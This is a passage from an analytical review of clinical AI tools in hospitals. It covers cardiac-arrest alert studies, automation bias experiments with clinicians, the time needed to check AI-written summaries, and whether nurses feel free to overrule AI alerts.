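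The researchers also calculated how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both response and arrest to explain the result away. It would take a risk ratio of about 3 for each link to remove the whole difference in arrests, but only about 1.5 to make the finding statistically inconclusive. The difference between a weekday morning and a Saturday night could plausibly be that large.

Timing creates another problem that such calculations do not address. Staff had 24 hours to respond, and a patient could be counted as having had a response only if he did not have an arrest before staff responded. If a nurse would have reached a patient six hours after the alert but his heart stopped after three, he would be counted in the group without a response, unless the study treated the resuscitation itself as one.

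A useless response to alerts can appear to prevent cardiac arrests if patients who arrest before staff see them are counted as having had no response. Suppose 2,000 patients have alerts, and staff plan to see a randomly chosen half of them exactly 12 hours later. Forty patients arrest within 24 hours of their alert, spread evenly over time and between the halves. In the half that staff plan to see, 10 patients arrest before the 12 hours are up and are counted in the no-response group. That group then has 30 arrests among 1,010 patients, while the response group has 10 among 990, so the response appears to cut the risk by about two-thirds.

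The same difficulty affects the finding that arrests and deaths were 10 times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours. Staff may have been slow because the ward was overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed ward could have harmed patients in other ways. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS.

A trial avoids these problems if it compares everyone before and after the software arrives, whether or not staff respond. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a trial of this kind that tests DeepCARS. Four Korean hospitals switched the software on at different times between April 2025 and March 2026, in random order. Before each switch, the software calculated scores that staff could not see, so the researchers know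 which patients would have triggered an alert. They will compare cardiac arrests in those patients with arrests in the patients who triggered alerts after the switch. They expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

VITAL-MD should give a much better estimate of what an optional alert achieves, but it randomises only four hospitals. Its planned size assumes that 6.7% of patients with alerts would have an arrest under usual care, whereas at Inha in 2023 only 1.6% of all patients with alerts had one. If arrests are that rare in the trial, it may miss a real benefit. Inha is also one of the four hospitals, although the protocol requires that hospitals have not used DeepCARS before. Its staff worked with the software in 2023, which could blur the before-and-after comparison.

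### The price of a required response

It is tempting to conclude that displays fail because nobody has to act on them. The studies differ in too many ways to support that:

| Study | Source of the warning | What staff had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMET | Heart monitors, vital signs, blood results | Nothing; an assessment was suggested | Randomised rooms on one heart ward | No improvement |
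| CONCERN | Patterns in nurses' charting | Nothing | Randomised units in four hospitals | Fewer deaths, more transfers to intensive care |
| Stanford | 31 items in the record | Meet and go through a checklist | Patients just above and below the threshold | Fewer escalations, no clear change in deaths |
| Inha | Four vital signs | Nothing; a review was optional | Patients with and without a response | Fewer arrests and deaths, but the groups are not comparable |

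CONCERN required no response and reported the largest fall in deaths, which makes it the strongest evidence against the idea that alerts work better when they require a response. The best evidence for the idea is the Stanford study, but it had a weaker design and measured a different outcome. Differences in the source of the warning, the kind of ward, the training and the way researchers counted transfers could each explain why CoMET and CONCERN had different results. Both trials also took place in hospitals that had helped to develop the software. No study in the table gave two groups of wards the same warning and required a response in only one of them. VITAL-MD will not make this comparison either, because its alerts are optional in all four hospitals.

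There is still a good case for requiring some response to an alert. An optional alert depends on staff having time to act on it, and they are likely to have the least time when several patients are getting worse at once. A rule also helps junior nurses who hesitate to call a doctor. The amount of discretion staff lose depends on what the rule requires.

Stanford's rule required staff to review the patient's case together but let them choose the treatment. In the example of 1,000 admissions, that would mean 123 meetings. If each took a nurse and a doctor 10 minutes, the meetings would take 41 hours of staff time, or about an hour and a half for each patient who was really deteriorating. Many hospitals would accept that. But staff could no longer decide that a patient needed no review, and the time would come from other patients who might need it more. Checklists that turn up nothing four times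 out of five can also become a formality, with both people ticking the boxes from memory.

A rule that requires treatment uses staff time, takes the decision away from the clinician and can harm patients. If every alert led to antibiotics and fluids, 95 patients in the example would receive them because of a false alert, and the extra fluid could harm someone with the same kidney disease as the woman in the invented case. A hospital could get some of the benefit by requiring review but leaving treatment optional, provided staff can record "seen, no change needed" without having to defend it later.

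## Automation bias: what it is and how large it is

A clinician who follows a wrong alert may harm a patient they would have treated properly without the software, whereas ignoring a correct alert usually leaves the patient no worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. Premise 3 of the review argument is that clinicians seldom follow wrong alerts, because those who look at the output notice its errors. Researchers have tested this premise by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Many followed it, although almost none of these experiments took place on a ward.

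### Commission and omission errors

The idea of automation bias comes from 1990s aviation research, in which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves.

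Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning makes a commission error. A pilot who misses falling oil pressure because no warning light came on makes an omission error.

In the hypothetical woman's summary, the false penicillin allergy could lead a registrar into a commission error, and the missing kidney disease into an omission error. He could avoid the first by questioning the allergy shown on the screen, but to avoid the second he would have to think of checking for a condition the summary does not mention.

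In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most studies found that decision support improves clinicians' performance overall, but Goddard and colleagues warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Goddard (2012) added in her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, that relatively little was known about how inaccurate output affects clinicians.

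One explanation for the bias is that people look for less information once a machine has given them an answer. This can't be the only explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed to see that the advice was wrong, but followed it anyway. So even if a log records that a doctor followed a source link and opened the note, she may not have taken in what it said.

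### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They argued that attention also plays a large part in automation bias, so the two overlap.

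A doctor who never checks a summary because her phone keeps ringing is complacent. If she reads "clot on the lung not excluded" in the admission note and still writes "pneumonia" because the summary does, she shows automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct output. They link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Medical researchers usually count errors from missing advice as automation bias too.

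Anchoring is the habit of staying too close to whatever information comes first, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or one's own guess. Researchers can measure how far advice moves somebody by calculating the weight of the advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the software's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5.

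Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a related method with 28 pathology experts and found that the software's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. They call this anchoring, but note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when it is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. A weight near 0.5 on the software's figure is therefore weak evidence of bias. Order also matters: clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

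Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from reasonable trust. Suppose a doctor answers 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the software answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree on 300, of which the software is right on 225 and the doctor on 75. If the doctor has nothing else to go on, she should accept the software's answer whenever they disagree, even though this means changing 75 correct answers to wrong ones.

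Usually the doctor has information besides the summary. If a patient's note contradicts the summary, the software's average record matters much less, because she can see that the summary is wrong about this patient. Following it anyway is automation bias. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice does not separate her from a doctor who had no way of knowing the advice was wrong.

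### Counting correct answers abandoned

Researchers can measure commission errors by asking the same clinicians to judge the same cases with and without advice, and counting how often wrong advice leads them to abandon a correct answer. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure and called each such change a negative consultation.

Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with software two weeks later. The software improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct assessments for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. Part of that 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts who judge the same image twice do not always agree with themselves, and the study had no group that judged the images twice without help.

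Such percentages depend on what the researchers divide by. For example, the advice might be wrong in ten of 100 cases. A doctor would have got eight of those ten right alone, but gives up four of the correct answers because of the advice. Those four errors are 4% of all cases, 40% of the cases with wrong advice and 50% of the wrong-advice cases the doctor would have got right alone. The same behaviour could therefore lead one hospital to think the problem small and another to switch the software off, depending on which figure it reads.

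Asking staff how much they trust the software is a poor substitute for these counts. In a 2026 experiment with 105 physicians, their ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed it.

### Wrong advice about breast cancer

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product, but the experimenters had assigned it themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, considers their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

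Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience considerably reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

A smaller study found that experience gave much stronger protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents' scores barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

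The senior residents may have done so well because the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. They rated their confidence in these estimates at the bottom of the scale, so they had noticed the errors. Real errors, such as a summary that leaves out the word "probable", are often harder to see than a cancer risk that is wrong by 40 points. The senior group also had only ten people, so it is weak evidence that a few years of training solve the problem.

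Wrong advice from a person can have the same effect. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice about chest X-rays, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, according to Sánchez. The experiment had only eight cases and mostly less experienced physicians. If its result holds, a wrong summary may be no more persuasive than a wrong handover from a colleague. But a faulty summariser can repeat its mistake across a hospital, while a colleague gives a handover to one person.

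### Training and language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors who understand language models resist their errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases.

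Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference in the 2025 preprint was 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the flawed group's six cases contained a planted error. If those physicians matched the other group on the three cases without errors, they would have scored about 23 points lower on the other three, before adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

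As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. The trial therefore doesn't prove that training does not work, though it is often cited as proof. It also had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians with flawed advice did worse than those with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done without AI.

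### When the machine misses something

Omission errors are closer to the problem of a summary that leaves out kidney disease, but far fewer researchers have measured them. Sánchez describes a 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, although the images were the same. With the AI, they apparently took the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

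Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one experiment, using a task like those junior doctors do on wards. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's prescriptions included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For some patients the software raised a correct alert, for some it gave no help, and for the others it failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one.

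The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the standard Australian drug reference was available from the same screen. Without the alert software, students still missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced that to 8.3%, but when the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students missed it 77.8% of the time. When the software gave a false alert, they withheld the safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without the software.

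| Task | Correct with right output | Correct with wrong or missing output | Correct without the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | Not tested |
| Rating mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | Not tested |
| Managing written breast cases, junior residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | Not tested |
| Managing written breast cases, senior residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | Not tested |
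| Finding cancers that the software missed | Does not apply | 39% | 71% |
| Noticing a dangerous prescription, students | 91.7% | 22.2% | 50.9% |
| Prescribing a safe drug, students | 94.7% | 35.7% | 92.6% |

The figure for missed alerts may overstate the effect of the omission, because the same scenarios included a false alert on another drug. The false alert could have drawn attention away from the dangerous drug or persuaded the student that the software had already found the problem. Another limitation is that the participants were students. Still, the experiment comes unusually close to combining premises 2 and 3, because the means of checking was on the screen and most students accepted the wrong output anyway.

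Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer, more complicated cases to make the bias worse, but found no effect from either. Rosbach and colleagues found that a time limit did not make pathologists abandon correct answers more often, though the resulting errors were larger. These results are hard to explain by inattention alone. They also suggest that hospitals should not expect a quieter ward to remove the bias, though interruptions in an experiment are much milder than the strain of a night on call.

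### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

A supporter of the review argument could still reply that clinicians will learn to distrust a system that keeps misleading them, because they see what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit from treatment. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label.

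The 105 physicians in that experiment treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well the treatment worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both. They gave 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

The label also changed the evidence the physicians saw. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving three untreated for comparison. About 19 of the 27 would have recovered, compared with about 12 of the 17 treated patients in the other group. The recovery rate is the same, but a physician who remembered the number of recoveries and not the rate would conclude that the label was right.

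In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they received it. The 118 physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

Neither experiment included physicians who saw the patients without labels, so the whole error cannot be attributed to the AI. The rating of 47.2 for patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates suggests that physicians overrate a treatment whenever most patients recover anyway. Members of the public made similar mistakes in an earlier study of the same design, which did not describe the classification as AI-based. The 20-point gap between the two groups is the part of the error that depends on the label.

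Vinas and colleagues also concede that deference might have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and hospitals train doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions, but it works less well for the final ratings, where the physicians only had to judge what the evidence had shown.

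Ward doctors know the diseases, which should help them. But outcomes arrive days later, often after the patient has moved to another team, and the registrar never sees what would have happened at a different dose. If 60 immediate and unambiguous outcomes did not correct a false label, ward experience is unlikely to correct an occasional omission.

### Evidence that doctors keep their own judgement

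The best contrary evidence comes from real consultations. PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested it with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). They randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it.

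The researchers then looked for signs that specialists were copying the reports, which should have made their notes on patients who had used PreA differ from their notes on other patients. An automated classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The notes also showed no significant differences in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the model's content.

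The result is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers did not plant errors or track what happened when a report was wrong. If most reports were right, doctors who copied them and doctors who reasoned for themselves would have written much the same notes. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, which left little time to scrutinise it. In a sample of patients who had used PreA, roughly a quarter to a third of the entries intended for comparison were blank, so they could not show whether the tool had influenced the doctor. Of the 72 specialists who found the tool useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, which suggests that those diagnoses had some effect.

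There is better evidence that doctors sometimes resist advice they should take. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but physicians who deferred to every suggestion would have scored far higher. Doctors can therefore rely on AI too much or too little, and perhaps the same doctor can do both.

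### How accurate the advice has to be

An aid that misleads people when it is wrong can still be worth having if it is right often enough. Let a be clinicians' accuracy without the aid, c their accuracy when its advice is right, and w their accuracy when its advice is wrong. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, clinicians who use it are right in p × c + (1 − p) × w of them. Setting this equal to a and solving for p gives the break-even point:

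p = (a − w) / (c − w)

With a at 75%, c at 90% and w at 40%, the break-even point is 35 / 50, or 70%. An aid that is right more often than that improves average accuracy. At 90%, the results for 1,000 cases would be:

| | Cases | Right without the aid | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 900 | 675 | 810 |
| Advice is wrong | 100 | 75 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 850 |

The aid corrects 135 wrong answers and makes 35 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 100. A hospital that saw only the net gain would not know about the 35 new errors, but it would reject a useful product if it saw only those errors.

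Most of the studies in the earlier table don't report a, so their break-even points can't be calculated. The data on students' prescriptions include a, c and w. For noticing dangerous drugs, a is 50.9%, c is 91.7% and w is 22.2%, which gives a break-even point of about 41%. The software would help even if it missed more than half of the dangerous prescriptions, because the students missed so many themselves. For safe drugs, the figures are 92.6%, 94.7% and 35.7%, and the break-even point is about 96%. Students rarely went wrong on safe drugs without help, so correct advice improved their accuracy only slightly, while false alerts reduced it greatly.

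Errors differ in severity, and withholding a safe drug may do less harm than giving a dangerous one. But the same software can be well above the threshold for one task and below it for another, so there is good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure for a product that writes whole summaries.

### Average gains and rare, serious cases

Counting every case equally can hide harm to the patients in most danger. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 patients have a routine problem, on which the advice is right 92% of the time, and 20 have something dangerous and unusual, on which it is right only 40% of the time. With the same values for a, c and w, the advice raises the number of correct decisions on routine patients from 735 to about 843 but lowers it on the dangerous cases from 15 to 12.

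Overall accuracy rises from 75% to about 85%, but three more people with a dangerous illness go untreated or get the wrong treatment. If one such mistake does more harm than about 36 routine ones, the hospital is worse off with the aid. A missed clot on the lung could easily be that much worse than a slightly wrong dose of a mild painkiller.

Researchers can look for omission errors caused by over-reliance if they follow patients for long enough. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds would have risen if readers had come to rely on an AI that missed them, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, so any omission errors did not outweigh the benefit. No comparable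 trial exists for ward summaries.

The formula also assumes that clinicians working alone would do equally well on the cases the machine gets right and those it gets wrong. If the machine fails mainly on hard cases, its bad advice does less harm, because clinicians would have struggled with them too. The harm is greater if it fails on easy ones, such as a kidney disease that any doctor reading the notes would have seen. In the example of 1,000 cases, if doctors alone would correctly answer 95 of the 100 cases with wrong advice, rather than 75, the aid would spoil 55 answers instead of 35.

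### Why planted errors can mislead in either direction

Researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see a few. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the trial of AI-trained physicians, one group received wrong suggestions in half of its cases. Hospitals would not knowingly buy software with error rates this high, so the average loss in these experiments is much larger than the average loss in practice.

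How people respond to a single wrong output is harder to predict. Participants who see repeated errors may become suspicious and catch more of them, and taking part in an experiment probably makes people more alert. A registrar whose last 200 summaries were correct has no such warning, so the experiments may understate the bias. They may also overstate it, because participants lacked much of what doctors normally use to catch mistakes, such as the patient in the bed, a nurse who knows her and a pharmacist who queries the order, and because their mistakes could not harm anyone.

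One of the few figures from clinical practice comes from a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease. The study looked at electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. That is a far better result than any group except the senior residents achieved in the laboratory experiments with wrong advice. But an electrocardiogram is easier to check than a summary of 12 notes, because the tracing is usually on the same page as the computer's reading.

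### What remains untested on wards

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images, diagnoses or prescriptions, where researchers can define the right answer in advance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A ward doctor, by contrast, reads a summary to learn what has happened to the patient, often before she has a question in mind, so researchers have no earlier answer of hers to compare with her final one.

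Duke's trial of Scout used real charts, but its researchers did not plant errors, so its good scores do not measure how often participants would have caught one. Reviews in which doctors grade AI summaries do not measure how often clinicians would catch errors at work either, because a grader's task is to look for mistakes, whereas a registrar at 3 am is deciding whether to get up and see a patient.

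The largest gap in the evidence is on omission errors. Researchers could measure these by giving doctors a real record and a summary with one important fact removed, such as kidney disease, and asking for a prescription. A second group would receive the complete summary, and a third the record alone. The doses prescribed would show how many doctors looked for the missing fact, and the third group would provide the measure of unaided accuracy that most existing studies lack. For now, the closest measurements of what clinicians do when a machine leaves something out come from studies of ten mammogram readers and 120 medical students.

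## Whether ward staff can check and overrule the machine

Premise 4 of the review argument is that ward staff have time to check the output and the freedom to overrule it. The clinicians in the automation bias experiments usually had only one task and no manager to answer to if they rejected the advice. Ward staff also need enough skill to recognise an error, and regular use of the software may weaken that skill.

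### Forty-seven errors on one round

Stanford's automated check flagged an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per ChatEHR summary. At that rate, a doctor who reads one summary for each of 20 patients in a morning would see about 47. Some would be false alarms, but she can't tell in advance which summaries contain real errors, so she would have to check every summary.

Checking takes longer the more claims a summary contains, and the five Scout summaries that Duke's reviewers checked by hand contained about 37 each. If a doctor needs 10 seconds to click a source link, read the passage and return, she needs about six minutes per patient and two hours for the round. If the round lasts three hours, each patient gets nine minutes, including the conversation, the examination and the orders. If she spends three of those minutes checking the summary against the record, she can open 18 of the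 37 links. She would miss about half of the 47 errors even if she recognised every one she looked at.

Omissions take longer to find because the reviewer has no link to follow. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that picks out sentences in the record that a summary may have wrongly left out. They set it to miss no more than 15% of the important omissions on average. For discharge summaries drawn from several notes, where the source text averaged 359 sentences, the software had to show the reviewer 236 of them. At four seconds a sentence, that takes about 16 minutes, so a thorough search for omissions in a long record means reading most of it. The summaries came from Llama 3.3, an older model, and a better one might leave out less. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians without this software found 50.4% of the omissions.

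*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) gives one of the few measured times for a full check. Two medical experts each spent 20 hours marking unsupported statements in 100 AI-generated summaries, or 12 minutes per summary, and they agreed on only about 67 of the 114 errors. A ward doctor might be quicker because she would not have to label errors by type, but she would also be less thorough.

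Doctors probably check far less than this. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians wrote summaries of complex patients using a program that linked to the underlying notes. They opened 252 links in 87 chart reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average ranged from 0.9 to 5.8 across patient cases.

| Way of checking | Time per patient | Round of 20 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
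| Open three source links | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | Observed number of links, 10 seconds each assumed |
| Open every source link | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 37 claims, 10 seconds each assumed |
| Mark every unsupported statement | 12 minutes | 4 hours | Measured with two experts |
| Read the sentences that might be missing | 16 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes | 236 sentences, 4 seconds each assumed |

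If the doctor opened three links per summary at random, she would look at about four of the 47 errors, but in practice she would choose which statements to check. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians who tested an interface with clickable sentences said it let them verify the clinically important statements and read past the others. This is a sensible use of 30 seconds, because a false allergy can do more harm than a wrong date, but the doctor can find only errors in statements she already thinks are important.

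Clinicians report checking much more when researchers ask them. The 56 regular users of generative AI in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70.3% of its output line by line before entering it into the record. Even at that rate, six of the 20 summaries would go unchecked, with about 14 errors in them, and people tend to overstate how much they check. Most of these users worked with ChatGPT on letters and discharge summaries. Those who trusted the output more checked less of it, although 64.3% of the group had already come across a clinically relevant error.

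Checking a summary takes time, but so does reading the record unaided. At the speeds measured in Duke's trial, 20 cases would take two hours with Scout, including the participants' own checks, and three and a quarter hours with the ordinary record.

Other trials in which physicians checked AI drafts found little or no time saving. The three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) rated 24 AI drafts about as good as their own reports and changed roughly 8% of the text, but did not feel they had saved significant time. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", because a physician still has to verify even an accurate draft in full. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* also found no statistically significant time saving, and some physicians ignored the summaries after noticing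 small inaccuracies. Software seems to save time when finding a fact takes much longer than confirming it. A hospital that requires a full review will probably not get the full time saving.

Newer systems may make fewer errors. At the rate the automated judge found in Scout's trial outputs, a round of 20 patients would contain about 15 errors, including false alarms. Fewer errors make patients safer, but the doctor still has 37 claims per summary to check. With 47 errors on the round, about one claim in 16 is wrong, so a doctor who opens 18 links per patient finds roughly one error per patient. With 15 errors, she finds about one error for every three patients. Checking then feels less worthwhile, which gives her more reason to stop.

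### Freedom to disagree

Having time to check an alert does not help a nurse who must act on it even after finding it wrong. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

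The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". Its software had only displayed a warning. The pressure came from a protocol that required staff to act on the warning, and from a senior colleague who enforced it. Hart had the time to look at his patient and the skill to interpret what he saw, but the treatment changed because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

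This is one nurse's account from an emergency department, and nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed the patient. The charge nurse also had a case, since delay in treating sepsis can kill and a nurse who refuses a protocol may be mistaken. Hart could point to a catheter as a reason to refuse, but the hypothetical woman on the medical ward has kidney disease that nobody can see from the bedside. If the summary leaves it out, her nurse has no grounds for refusing.

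Hospitals can also limit staff's freedom to decide which alerts deserve attention. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He told Scientific American that hospital policy nevertheless requires bedside staff to assess each one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that its care teams make the decisions. Both statements can be true, because nurses may be free to reject an alert only after taking the time to assess it.

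Staff sometimes overrule a product as a group. Nurses at UC Davis Health in California used a right in their union contract to question managers about BioButton, a chest sensor that sent vague alerts about changing vital signs. Melissa Beebe, the union representative, says managers took such questions as resistance to technology. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This outcome required a strong union and managers who were willing to end the pilot.

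Surveys suggest that many nurses feel less free to overrule AI than hospitals say they are. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 American nurses in August 2026 (TechTarget, *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*). Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 56% said that managers treat its output as objective even when it lacks context. Disagreeing also makes extra work, since 57% said they had to write more documentation to explain exceptions. A third of the nurses were less willing to report a near miss, which is worrying because hospitals need such reports to learn about faulty software.

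With 202 respondents, the 38% could be off by about seven points either way even if the sample were random. The remaining 62% may include nurses who were unsure. The survey also covered AI for staffing, so the 38% does not measure only fear of overruling clinical alerts. The sample also seems to contain unusually heavy users of AI. Two-thirds of the Black Book nurses used predictive risk alerts, while only 25% of nurses in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, another 2026 survey, had personally used any AI tool at work in the previous 30 days. In that survey, 40% said nurses have no meaningful say in which tools their employer chooses.

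A November 2026 report by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre, has more detail but an even narrower sample. According to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, the researchers held focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to National Nurses United. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as one of the most forceful union critics of AI in the workplace, though it does not reject the technology outright. The institute calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

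Much of the report concerns software that schedules or monitors. More than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals use Timpani, which plans nurses' shifts 30 days ahead. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change its schedules, and another account describes an intensive care shift left badly short of staff. HCA replied that nurse managers can change or override schedules, and that comments from "16 people affiliated with a union" are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effects. The researchers concede that they cannot say how common these experiences are, but the sample can show that some nurses believe they cannot overrule the schedule, even where the company says that managers can. The schedule matters to premise 4 because it determines how many patients each nurse has, and so how much time she has to question an alert.

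### Losing the skill to catch errors

The most cited evidence that AI erodes skill comes from a colonoscopy study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, or about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000.

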